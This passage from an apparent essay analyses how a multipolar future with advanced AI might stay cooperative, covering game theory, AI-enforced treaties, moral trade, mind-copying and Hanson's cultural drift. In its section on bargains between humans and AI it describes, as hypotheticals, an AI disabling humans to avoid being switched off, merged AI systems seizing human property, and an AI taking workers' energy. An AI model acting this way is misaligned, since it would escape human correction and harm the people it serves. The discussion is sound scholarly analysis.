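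Even Buterin would accept some central control over AI hardware in an emergency. If making companies and users liable for damage proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. Any one of these bodies could halt most of the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign. It could not order anyone to do anything else, so it would be much weaker than a world government. But a power that feared losing the race to build stronger AI would have good reason to try to take control of one of the bodies.

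### When repeated dealings sustain cooperation

Cooperation can last without an enforcer if the parties expect to meet again. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two powers decide each year whether to honour an agreement. If both honour it, each gets the reward payoff *R* of 3. If both break it, each gets the punishment payoff *P* of 1. If only one breaks it, it gets the temptation payoff *T* of 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, each power gets more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does.

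Now suppose each power promises to honour the agreement until the other breaks it, and never again after that. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be how much a power cares about next year compared with this year. It is lower if the power is impatient, and also if the relationship might end for some other reason. Honouring the agreement forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it is worth *T* now and *P* in every later year, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Honouring it is at least as good if

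*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A power that cares at least half as much about next year as about this one will therefore keep its word. Caring this much about the future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two powers that both expect betrayal have no reason to start cooperating.

Cooperation requires a higher *δ* if cheating takes time to detect. A power that can secretly build weapons for *k* years gets a payoff of 5 in each of those years, and keeps its word only if *δ*^*k* is at least 0.5.

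| Years of cheating before the other side responds | Lowest *δ* that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

Long-lived AI systems might have a *δ* very close to 1, and good monitoring would keep *k* small. For both reasons, they could be better than human governments at cooperating without a ruler.

However, this calculation assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. If one betrayal could defeat the other power permanently, the cheater would receive 5 in every later year too. Suppose the attempt works with probability *p* and otherwise leaves both sides in the bad outcome, worth 1 a year. Cheating is then the better choice if 5*p* + (1 − *p*) is greater than 3, which means *p* is above 50%. The discount factor cancels out, so patience does not protect the agreement above that threshold.

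Patience can even make war more likely. If victory were certain but took ten years of war, during which the attacker got nothing, an attacker with a *δ* of 0.9 would stay at peace, while one with a *δ* of 0.96 would attack because it cares more about the gains that come after the war. The case for lasting cooperation therefore needs far-sighted parties and either strong defences or an approximate balance of power.

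Mistakes also matter over very long periods. If neither side ever forgives a breach, one false alarm ends the agreement, and a million years leave plenty of time for one. Under a more forgiving strategy, each side punishes a breach for a while and then returns to cooperation. Two powers could then quarrel hundreds of times and still be cooperating at the end, as long as no quarrel destroyed either of them.

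### Competition as a source of cooperation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that competition among trillions of AI systems need not eliminate kindness, though many people fear that any system that put effort into kindness would lose to one that did not. He pointed out that human kindness itself came out of fierce competition. Groups whose members helped one another did better than lone fighters, so evolution favoured friendship, which rewards helpers, and anger, which punishes cheats. Even envy is useful, because it turns people against anyone who is growing too powerful. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. Millidge expects that AI societies might arrive at similar values for similar reasons.

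Competition also does not always end with one winner. Plankton live in water that is much the same everywhere and compete intensely for light, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against the strongest.

He thinks cooperative values emerge only under certain conditions. The parties need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. Coalitions still work when one power is stronger than each of its rivals but weaker than all of them together. The parties must also have something to gain from trade. An AI system that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to offer each other than two people with dozens of interests. Finally, the parties need to communicate, remember how others behaved,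 and have some way to catch liars.

Millidge's last condition is that computation must be limited. "Do not steal" is a useful rule for a creature that cannot work out each time whether it would get away with stealing. An AI system that could work this out every time wouldn't need the rule. It might still almost never steal, but only because it would almost always calculate that it wouldn't get away with it.

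AI systems could meet several of these conditions better than humans do. They might never forget a betrayal, and they might exchange thoughts directly or inspect one another's internal workings. It is much less certain that they would be equal in power. One reason ancient Egypt did not conquer the world is that a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI ruler could send copies of itself instead. Anything that makes cooperation easier among allies may therefore also make a single empire easier to run. Millidge accepts that the process could end in a singleton, perhaps because many minds merge.

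It is also unclear whether the values that worked for humans would be the best strategy for AI. Humans evolved affection and a sense of fairness while living in small groups of near-equals whose minds they could not read. A machine that can check its partner's code may need only a contract to cooperate. Worker ants cooperate more closely than people do, but many species attack ants from other colonies on sight. Copies of one AI model may resemble an ant colony more than a town of strangers. So competition could produce plenty of cooperation without tolerance or kindness.

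Cooperation without a ruler could also leave humans out. People have built huge cooperative economies and still keep billions of animals in factory farms, because animals cannot bargain or retaliate. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on law and property after AGI, assumes that AI will completely outcompete humans economically. Humanity's share of the future would then depend on existing laws, contracts and property rights surviving, which is most likely if AI systems benefit from them too. If AI-run firms held their assets under the same laws as human shareholders, seizing human property might make every other owner nervous. That would be a real incentive to leave human property alone, but states have often confiscated the property of one minority while respecting everyone else's.

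### The right to leave

Peace between powers doesn't guarantee that each of them treats its own people well. Liberal pluralists answer this problem with the right of exit. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world of many small societies, each with its own way of life, in which people can move to whichever suits them. A global body called UniGov can overrule these societies. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* discusses the essay and explains that UniGov has a very narrow mandate, which is to make sure that every society lets people leave.

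This view appeals because nobody has to settle what a good life is. Monks and hedonists can each have their own island, and a community that turns cruel should lose its members. *The technology of liberalism* warns that AI may not help this kind of society by default, because it could do more for people who want to maximise a single measure of good than for those who want to leave others free to choose. The essay proposes speeding up the technologies that help the second group.

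*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more confident about familiar institutions. It argues that people who worry about the far future have underestimated free markets combined with democratic governments that correct their failures. It compares these people to Marx, who saw real trends in a time of radical change but wrongly concluded that they would lead to a crisis capitalism could not survive. Wages are now far higher than in his day. The comparison is a fair warning against projecting trends too confidently, but wages rose in economies that still needed workers. An economy with AGI, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term, would not need them, because AGI could do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

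If machines do all the work, citizens' ability to leave becomes a weaker check on rulers. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes suffers when they go, but one that relies on machines may lose nothing, and a cruel government might be glad to see its critics leave. Leaving would still protect the people who got out, as long as somewhere would accept them.

Someone must also stop a society from closing its borders. If UniGov has enough force to overrule every society, it is a singleton, although one with few duties, and nobody has a right of exit from it. If the societies enforce the right together, each would prefer to leave the work to the others. Suppose that freeing the people of a closed society would take 10 units of resources and bring each of nine neighbours a benefit worth 2 units. The benefits total 18, but no neighbour would act alone. They would have to agree to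 share the burden, and that agreement would face all the difficulties of repeated games. A well-armed society could also make intervention too dangerous, because strong defences protect closed societies just as well as free ones.

The right to leave could become empty even if nobody violated it. A community of digital minds might design its new members to be incapable of wanting to leave, whatever their lives were like. To prevent this, UniGov would have to regulate which minds anyone may create and judge whether contented minds are content for the wrong reasons, which would make its mandate much less narrow. Human parents already raise children to love their community, so it would be hard to decide what to forbid, but a rule against creating minds that could never change their opinion seems a reasonable place to start.

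Digital minds also complicate the freedom to leave. If a woman leaves but the community keeps a copy of her mind, the copy is still trapped there. Distance would be a problem for everyone. News from a society 100 light years away is 100 years old when it arrives, and the journey takes at least another 100 years, so anyone who sets out will reach a society at least 200 years older than the one they chose.

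### The Culture and *Deep Utopia*

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987 to 2012, are probably the best-known picture of a happy society with superintelligent machines. The Culture has no money, hardly any laws, and more wealth than anyone can use. Machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. Much of its order rests on reputation. A drone follows a murderer to prevent a second killing, and people stop inviting him to parties. Other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. Anyone can leave, and one faction broke away over the Culture's war with the Idiran empire.

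The Minds seem to cooperate without a ruler in the way Millidge describes, as many near-equals who talk constantly and remember everything. The humans, by contrast, could not remove the Minds, outvote them on anything that mattered to the Minds' survival, or defend themselves if the Minds changed. The humans' freedom lasts because Banks gave the Minds good values and let them keep those values for thousands of years.

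In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give human life a purpose if technology could do everything people now do for themselves. He assumes that humanity has developed superintelligence safely and governed it well. This assumption suits a book about meaning, since boredom could trouble the citizens of a world state as much as those of a thousand independent cities. But it means that he takes cooperation as given and largely leaves open whether there would be one ruler or many powers.

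## The view that bargains, enforced treaties or joined minds could settle conflict

War destroys things that both sides want, so two powers about to fight could usually both do better by agreeing on terms first. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents such agreements. Any settlement meant to last thousands of years has to remove those obstacles. Supporters of AI-enforced treaties hope to remove them while the parties stay separate. A more radical idea is that the parties could join their goals, or even their minds, so that they are no longer separate sides that could fight.

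### Why powers fight when a deal would be better

Suppose two powers, North and South, both claim a territory worth 100. North would win a war with 60% probability and South with 40%, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. North can expect 48 from fighting (60% of the remaining 80) and South 32. A peaceful 60/40 split gives North 12 more than war and South 8 more. Because peace saves the 20 that war would destroy, any split that gives North between 48 and 68 is better than war for both of them, as long as neither enjoys gambling. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

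Private information can hide the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. If North believes it has a 70% chance of winning and South believes it has a 65% chance, North will hold out for 56 and South for 52, which together exceed 100. They could compare evidence, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan was stronger than most Russian leaders believed, and it was willing to compromise. But Russia had no reason to trust Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

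Better information about each side's strength, which AI inspectors might provide, doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a few years into a long civil war, both sides usually know each other's abilities well but keep fighting. In 1939, Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted and decided it would rather fight than grant it.

Fearon's second obstacle is that a power may be unable to commit itself to a deal. His third is that some stakes seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that helped start the Franco-Prussian War. He finds the third less convincing, because rivals can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. A lottery that gives North a 60% chance of the throne is better for both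 sides than war. But if South loses the draw, it gets nothing and could still expect 32 from fighting, so the lottery settles the dispute only if something makes the loser accept the result.

### How growing power undoes a deal

Now suppose the territory yields 100 in every decade for ten decades, and that a war would permanently reduce this to 80. If the odds stay at 60 to 40, South can expect 320 in total from fighting immediately, and North can expect 480. A permanent 60/40 split would give South 400 and North 600.

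But suppose both know that North's chance of winning will jump to 90% after the first decade. From then on, South could expect only 8 a decade from war, so North could demand 92 and South would have to accept. North might sincerely promise not to do this, but nothing would force it to keep its promise. At most, South can count on peace to bring it everything the territory yields in the first decade, plus what it could expect to win by fighting in the second.

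| North's chance of winning after the first decade | Most South can count on from peace | South's expected gain from war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 60% | 388 | 320 | Peace is possible |
| Jumps to 69% | 323 | 320 | Peace is barely possible |
| Jumps to 90% | 172 | 320 | South attacks |
| Climbs evenly to 90% over nine decades | 364 | 320 | Peace is possible |

South attacks in the third case even though it doesn't expect North to attack later. As Fearon puts it, a declining power fears the peace it will have to accept. The last row shows why Powell stresses shifts that are both large and rapid. If North grows slowly, it can keep offering South terms it will accept each decade.

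North could also avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. But conceding a source of power can make the problem worse. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

An advantage for whoever strikes first can also make every deal unsafe. If North would win 80% of the time by attacking first, and South 60% of the time, North would need at least 64 from a deal to have no reason to attack, and South at least 48. Together they would need 112, which is more than there is to divide. Repeated dealings don't solve this, because a defeated power may never get to retaliate.

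*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to the race for advanced AI and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A country about to build AGI well before its rivals is in much the same position as North at the end of the first decade.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

North cannot promise to leave its future army idle, but it might be able to build an army that would refuse to break the treaty. This is the idea behind the million-year treaty based on Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Applied to North and South, the steps would be roughly these:

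1. The two governments agree on a text, here a permanent 60/40 split.
2. They train an AI system to understand the text and to have upholding it as its goal.
3. Experts from both sides examine the system until they are satisfied that it has this goal.
4. Both countries build all their military and police machines to obey the treaty and to refer unclear cases to the system.
5. Those machines look for attempts to build forces outside the treaty, and stop them.
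6. Both countries keep copies of the original system, as a single government would, to check that the working systems haven't drifted.

If North's government ordered its army to take more land in the second decade, the army would refuse. South could foresee this in the first decade, so it would have no reason to attack. But the treaty has to take effect before North's power jumps, because afterwards North could expect 72 a decade from war and would no longer want a treaty that gave it 60.

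Besides the wording, South would have to verify that the enforcing system had the right goal, with no hidden instruction to change sides on a signal. It would also have to verify that the machines ran the system the experts had examined, that there was no secret factory, data centre or drone fleet, and that nobody could retrain or replace the enforcers later. The advances in interpretability that MacAskill counts on would help most with checking the goal. The other checks concern buildings, chips and supply chains, so they would need inspectors on site.

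Ordinary arms inspection is less demanding but also less effective. Suppose North has 60 under the treaty and could secretly build a force that was certain to win, which would leave it with 80 after the damage from war. If inspectors discovered the force, war would follow at the usual odds, which is worth 48 to North. Cheating would then pay off only if the chance of discovery were below 62.5%, so even mediocre inspectors could deter it. If North's chance of winning an open war rose to 90%, though, North would do better by fighting even if it were sure to be caught. Inspectors could then only tell South that the treaty was over, while a treaty that controlled North's army could still hold.

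A serious objection is that a binding treaty would be hardest to verify when it is most needed, which is when one power is about to pull ahead. Its most important systems are then new, secret and poorly understood, and a small hidden force could be decisive. An inspector who could study a military AI closely enough to confirm its goals might also learn how to copy or defeat it, which is the problem Japan faced in 1904. A jointly guarded laboratory might let experts examine a system without taking anything away, and the powers could sign before either knew who would lead. But a power that expects to win within a year has little reason to wait for inspectors. The objection seems strongest against the first treaty, because verified systems that already ran both armies could help check their own successors.

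### Dividing space among value systems

A deal is easier to make, and perhaps to keep, if the parties want different things. *Stratified Utopia* applies this idea to the whole reachable universe. It contrasts mundane values, such as raising children or protecting a holy city, with exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern Earth and the fairly near future, so extra galaxies do little to satisfy them. More resources, however distant, always help satisfy exotic values. The essay therefore proposes giving Earth and its surroundings to mundane values and almost everything else to exotic ones.

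Suppose the mundane side's satisfaction is *x*/(*x* + 0.0001), where *x* is its share of all resources, and the exotic side's satisfaction equals its share. An even split leaves the mundane side 99.98% satisfied and the exotic side 50% satisfied. If the mundane side keeps 1%, both sides are 99% satisfied.

Space would then consist of shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, people would live much as they do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. People in the next shells out would live for centuries, those beyond them would have partly mechanical bodies, and those further still would live in simulated worlds. The outermost shells might contain no people, only matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever the exotic values favour. The essay prefers a division by distance to one by date. Under a division by date, exotic values would take over Earth after a million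 years, and somebody would arrive to convert the descendants of the people living there.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5%. It would require that resources go to whoever values them most, that both kinds of values have comparable influence when the resources are divided, that the people holding those values still want different things by then, and that the division lasts. If these four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would have about a 47% chance of being met.

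The third condition could easily fail. Someone who wants to be richer than their neighbours might want a distant galaxy because the neighbours have one. An AI system told to make its owner as much money as possible would also compete for distant resources. The essay suggests that even war could produce the shells, because each side would fight hardest for what it valued most. But a war could equally end with one side taking everything. The division would leave the exotic side with about 99% of all resources. If that side later wanted Earth too, the people of the inner shells would need very strong defences or an enforced treaty.

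### Trade between moral views

Dividing space in this way is a case of moral trade, which Toby Ord defines in *Moral Trade* as an exchange after which both parties think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved.

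MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade of this kind is the most plausible route to a future close to the best possible. It could work even if only a minority held the correct moral view and cared about acting on it. That minority could buy what it valued most, such as better treatment for digital minds, from people who cared little about it. Two groups might also share resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise.

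The gains from bargaining shrink when both groups want as much as possible of the same resource and have incompatible plans for it. Two religions that value worship above everything but disagree about which god to worship have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Compromise may also become much harder as people grow richer. While they are fairly poor, a modest share of resources may satisfy most of their wants, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be ones that no amount of wealth can satisfy.

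Threats could make bargaining dangerous. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he pays her. Bob loses if he pays, and loses more if he refuses and she carries out the threat. If a unit of resources spent on cruelty does as much harm as 100 units could do good, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would cancel the good done by the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion. They doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, since those who profit from threats would have reason to object.

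Trade also fails if no one in power holds the correct moral view, which may happen when a handful of people hold all the power. It fails as well if the law forbids it, and under majority rule, voters might ban something they care little about even if a minority values it greatly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to existing bans on psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as bans on some of the best experiences people can buy.

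### Bargains between humans and stronger AI

The law currently treats an AI system as its maker's property. If a company wanted to switch off a system whose goals differed from its own, the courts and police would support the company. A capable system might therefore try to disable humans first, and humans who expected this would have reason to act sooner. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model the conflict as a game. If the two sides leave each other alone, each scores 3,000. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker scores 5,000 and the opponent scores zero. If both attack, each scores 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

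A contract not to fight would be worthless, because a side that attacked and won would leave no court to punish it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems ordinary legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each such trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trades can continue indefinitely, whereas a war happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

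This calculation treats distant trades as worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds the 5,000 from a successful attack only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A side that discounts the future by 5% a year would need about 86 trades a year to reach that threshold.

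Peace is also not guaranteed when trade is worth more than attack, because a side that expects to be attacked should still attack. If all future trade is worth 10,000, each side should trade as long as it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that the other will trade too. If trade is worth only 5,100, each side needs to be at least 91% sure. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs legal rights would help by showing that humans intend to trade.

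Humans have leverage in this model because they have something to sell and because they might win a war, or at least do a great deal of damage. They could even prepare to destroy whatever an AI system might try to capture, as retreating armies have burned their own crops.

People might also still have work to sell after AI became better at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable.

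This leverage could disappear if the AI system were short of something that people need to live, such as energy. Suppose the energy that keeps one worker alive would let the system produce 50 units of value, and the worker produces only 5. The system would gain more by taking the energy than by hiring the worker. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger, and accept that an AI system able to win quickly, with few resources and without much damage, would have little reason to bargain.

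Trade may also hasten that moment. Trading computing power to an AI system resembles handing over the Finnish islands, because each trade could strengthen the system's position in the next negotiation. Salib and Goldstein would respond by denying AI systems the right to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep extensive secrets. But humans would have to enforce these limits against systems that were growing stronger. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a response to their article, notes that almost nobody else has formally modelled bargaining between humans and AGI, so there are few other models to test their conclusions against.

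### Copies of one mind

Parties that want exactly the same thing don't need to bargain. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of one AI system may amount to a single actor, provided that their goals are identical and they can coordinate. Copying a system doesn't guarantee identical goals. Copies of an AI system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible all want the same outcome, but copies of a miser who wants money for himself would each want to be the one who has it. The Politburo of Stalin copies that MacAskill imagined would hold together only if each copy cared more about the regime than about leading it.

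Even selfish copies might cooperate because they think alike. Suppose two of them face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but only once. If there is a chance *q* that both will make the same choice, a copy that cooperates has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and one that betrays has an expected payoff of *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperation has the higher expected payoff if *q* is above about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists say it isn't, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so betrayal has the higher payoff whatever the other copy does.

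In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition could make software emulations of human brains much more cooperative than people are. He imagined emulations that could replace most workers. An owner could copy the best one thousands of times and replace tired or outdated copies with fresh ones. Emulations that accepted deletion for the good of their group would have an advantage over those that resisted. Shulman expected this pressure to favour "superorganisms", groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole, as worker ants do. He thought such groups could endanger human values but could also make global coordination easier.

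Robin Hanson, who had written about emulations since the 1990s, doubted that evolution pushes so generally towards superorganisms. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he instead imagined clans of copies descended from one person. Members would trust one another more than they trusted strangers, and a clan might act as a unit in law, finance and politics, but its members would still have their own jobs and friends. Many copies would exist for only a few hours, to do one task. Hanson thought they might see their end as something like forgetting an afternoon. If so, they could accept it without being as devoted to their clan as an ant is to its colony.

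A few closely united groups could become very powerful if Shulman is right, whereas if Hanson is right there might be thousands of clans, and the problems Fearon describes would remain between them. In either case, copying reduces betrayal within a group, but the copies still share the same errors, which makes their majority votes less reliable. A group that trusts only its own members may never hear from anyone who can see the mistake. It is also uncertain whether copies would keep consenting to deletion. A worker may agree on Monday that her copies can be deleted on Friday, but by Friday a copy may have made a friend or started a poem, and no longer agree.

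### Merged goals

AI systems with different goals might stop being rivals by merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI systems could combine their goals into those of one unified agent. Scott Alexander had called such a deal a "values handshake" a year earlier. Two systems could jointly design a successor, check that it gave each system's goals the agreed weight, and then hand over their resources to it. Because the successor would be a single agent, there would be no separate parties left to bargain or break the agreement.

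Choosing the weights is hard because a system's weight may not match the share of resources it gets. Suppose one system wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and the successor maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples. Each paperclip counts for more, so if both products take the same resources to make, the successor will make only paperclips. The staple system will get nothing despite its 40% weight. If the successor instead maximises 0.6 × log(paperclips) + 0.4 × log(staples), it will spend 60% of its resources on paperclips and 40% on staples. Systems that value every extra unit equally would have to write the shares into the successor's goal, or draw lots.

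The two systems would also have to agree on how much weight each gets, and each would have reason to exaggerate its strength. One could keep a secret reserve outside the merger, so the handshake needs much the same verification as an enforced treaty. The merger does remove the need for later negotiations. But no independent system would remain to notice if the successor had misunderstood the deal, whereas a treaty leaves two separate parties that can object.

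Hanson, among others, had hoped that laws shared with AI systems would protect people. Wei Dai concluded that systems able to merge might not need those laws to deal with one another, and could then take human property without risking their own.

### Group minds

People might one day join their minds as well. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola described artificial connections between brains. Weak connections might work like faster conversation, while much stronger connections could merge two people into one mind, like a split-brain operation in reverse. Sotala and Valpola thought one route to merging would be an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with one another. People might also share particular memories without merging permanently.

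*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), by John Danaher and Steve Petersen, argues that hivemind societies are plausible enough to take seriously and could allow a desirable form of flourishing, even though most people find the idea frightening. A group mind could remove misunderstandings that no contract can prevent, because its members would know one another's intentions directly. If the minds merged completely, there would be no separate members to deceive or exploit.

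But easy access to one another's thoughts could spread a delusion or a manipulative idea through the group before anyone had examined it. Partial links might avoid this by letting members think alone and criticize ideas independently before sharing their conclusions, but that privacy would also let them keep secrets and break promises.

People could consent to joining a group mind beforehand, although they might not be able to imagine what they were agreeing to. The group mind might later sincerely approve of the merger, but the merger would have helped create the preferences behind that approval. A right to exit would be difficult to apply. If ten people joined and the group mind later wanted to divide, there might be no way to restore the original ten, and any new individuals would never have agreed to anything.

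## The view that competition would wear down any arrangement

Treaties and mergers bind only those who join them. If a small group stays outside and grows slightly faster than everyone else, it will eventually become the larger side, and it may see no reason to respect terms it never accepted. Several writers therefore doubt that any arrangement, good or bad, would last. Most of them expect whatever spreads fastest to gradually replace what people had hoped to keep, without a dramatic overthrow.

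### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a group starts at one millionth of the size of the rest of the world and grows 1% a year faster. Its relative size rises by a factor of 1.01 each year, so it catches up after ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) years, or about 1,400. After another 1,400 years, the rest of the world would be one millionth of the group's size.

| Yearly growth advantage | Years to draw level from one thousandth | From one millionth | From one billionth |
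|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.01% | 69,000 | 140,000 | 210,000 |

The group's starting size matters little. Shrinking it from one millionth to one billionth makes the process take only 50% longer, while cutting the group's advantage to a tenth makes it take ten times as long. Even the slowest case in the table takes well under a million years, the length of the imagined treaty.

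However, growth needs resources. A group that grew by 1% a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10^43 times its original size. That factor is far larger than the number of stars in the observable universe, so growth would have to slow long before then. If other groups can defend what they hold, the group can grow only into what nobody has claimed. If the others hold 90% of everything, it can never get more than 10%. Whether defence would be that easy in space is disputed, and nearly everything will still be unclaimed when settlement begins, so the group would have room to grow at first.

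### Hanson on lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warned that AGI could let one set of values dominate indefinitely, partly because software can be copied perfectly and can last forever. Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that MacAskill had mixed up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation. In the other, nobody would take over, but competition in a stable environment might gradually make the fittest values the most common.

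Hanson thinks immortality is far from enough for a takeover. Biologists long regarded bacteria as immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. Immortality doesn't keep values the same either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations need never die, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it "rots" as programmers keep changing it. MacAskill's scenario therefore needs a power that somehow keeps its values stable and also defeats everyone else. The only story Hanson finds remotely suited to this has a single AI system improving itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, and he has long doubted it. He thinks even a power that won the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

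Old software usually stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, even though its own bits are intact. The error correction that Forethought described would protect the bits but would not prevent this. A world government might prevent it by keeping the program's surroundings the same, but a power with rivals can't, because it has to respond to whatever they invent. Hanson's point is therefore a stronger argument against permanence in a multipolar world than under a ruler who has already defeated all rivals.

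Hanson worried more about MacAskill's remedies, which were institutions that would preserve a variety of values, stop any one country from growing too dominant, and give humanity time to reflect. Hanson replied that a body strong enough to do this could also lock in everyone's values. He guessed that competition might make values converge in the long run, but that they would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition. He also suspected that many people want such a power because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

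### Cultural drift

Hanson has since come to worry that competition among human cultures is now too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that culture improves by natural selection, as people copy one another's behaviour and successful ways of life spread. In his view, selection can keep cultures well adapted only if there are many of them, failure has serious consequences, and their surroundings and norms change slowly enough for selection to keep up.

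He thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, its population doubled about once in a thousand years, and war, famine or disease soon wiped out a culture that changed for the worse. Nation states then merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and elites everywhere now largely share a single culture. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, cultures rarely die out, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

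This argument applies only to behaviour that people find hard to vary on their own. One firm can try a new machine, and others can copy it if it works. But in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson points out that norms about parenthood, law and morality are often shared across whole societies, so few people can test an alternative.

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He projects that the world's population will shrink and innovation will stop, and that insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every 20 years, will come to dominate within a few centuries. The arithmetic works if the trend holds. A group that makes up one person in 20,000, roughly the Amish share today, would need a little over 14 doublings, or about 290 years, to match the present world population. He expects that such groups would then grow rich and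 peaceful, form a world culture, and start to drift in turn.

Hanson's interviewer, in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, doubts that a falling population would make innovation collapse. The economist Charles Jones, whose models Hanson relies on, has written that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. The interviewer also finds Hanson's position somewhat circular, because Hanson blames modern culture's troubles on its escape from natural selection but wants to save parts of that culture from natural selection. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why he needs a theory of evolution if his worry is just that a liberal culture will disappear. The theory does add a reason to expect the loss to happen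 repeatedly.

Cultural drift also complicates Hanson's warning about central powers. If a single world culture drifts because nothing competes with it, a world government might drift too. It could keep its monopoly on force for centuries while its values drifted far from what its founders wanted. Its values would not be locked in, but its subjects would still be unable to escape its rule.

AI could restore competition. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that people could make digital minds faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall to whatever it costs to keep a mind running. Groups with badly adapted cultures would then fail quickly. But he sees no reason for digital minds' norms to be more stable than human ones, and he thinks strict human control would stop them from forming separate cultures. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more hopeful, because people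 seem more willing to let capitalism run the world of AI than their own lives. He thinks this could fail if people love AI systems enough to shield them from the market, or fear them enough to tie them to human culture. One reader replied that the obvious way for AI cultures to adapt would be to cut humans out altogether, which might indeed happen.

### Whether values affect success

Two AI systems, one with the goal of filling the galaxy with art and the other with paperclips, could follow the same plan for a long time. Both could build factories, settle planets and arm themselves before starting on their different projects. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examined the idea that people with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy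 by showing that the first player could have copied it. If the assumption held, people who started with 30% of the world's power could expect their values to keep about 30% of the influence over the future.

*Will Values and Competition Decouple?*, an essay from 2022, gives at least a 30% probability to a future in which this fails and competition keeps shaping values indefinitely. The argument has three steps:

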